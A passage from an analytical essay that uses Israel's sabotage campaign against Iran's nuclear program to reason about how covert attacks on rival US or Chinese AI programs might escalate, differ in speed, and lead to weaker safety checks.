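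The order of events gives this only modest support. Cohen's interview was the most provocative of the boasts, but Iran's first direct attack came almost three years later. A strike that Israel did not claim ended Iran's restraint. It killed senior officers inside a diplomatic compound, and official silence could not make that look minor. Maha Yahya of the Carnegie Endowment wrote at the time that Iran's retaliation had brought the decades-long shadow war into the open and apparently set new rules of engagement.

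Openness may have had a slower effect, by giving Iranian hawks a list of unanswered humiliations to cite. Records of the debates in Tehran before 13 April 2024 would show whether the hawks cited them. The most recent disclosures could also be a result of open conflict rather than a cause of it, since the ten officials spoke to ProPublica after the June war, when Israel had little left to deny.

### How an AI race would differ

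**The victim of an attack on an AI program would be stronger than Iran.** Iran had no bomb and faced two nuclear-armed enemies with better conventional forces. It was patient largely because it was weak, so its patience is a poor guide to how China or the United States would respond to even one year of sabotage, let alone fifteen. But Israel moved to open war once it judged that Iran could no longer hurt it badly. Neither China nor the United States could conclude that about a rival with a large nuclear arsenal, so sabotage is less likely to lead to bombing.

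**An AI program would move faster than Iran's nuclear program.** Israel had time to spend years recruiting agents, try one method after another and wait out American objections, and Iran had time to absorb each attack before the next. If an AI project could reach a decisive stage within a year or two, an attacker would have to go through the same steps much faster, and might follow a disappointing act of sabotage with a strike within weeks.

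Private companies would own many of the AI targets. The Iranian state owned Natanz, so it could describe a wrecked workshop there as a damaged shed and correct that account when it chose. A publicly traded American company would have much less freedom to do that.

For years American presidents stopped Israel from bombing Iran, and in April 2024 Washington passed messages between the two countries and helped shoot down the missiles Iran fired at Israel. Neither the United States nor China has an ally more powerful than itself, so nobody could restrain whichever one attacked the other's AI programs.

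Iran tended to respond to sabotage by increasing enrichment, and that response would carry over most easily to AI. A Chinese laboratory that discovered tampering could persuade its government to give it more chips and require fewer safety checks. The government could do this without launching missiles, proving who was responsible or announcing anything publicly.
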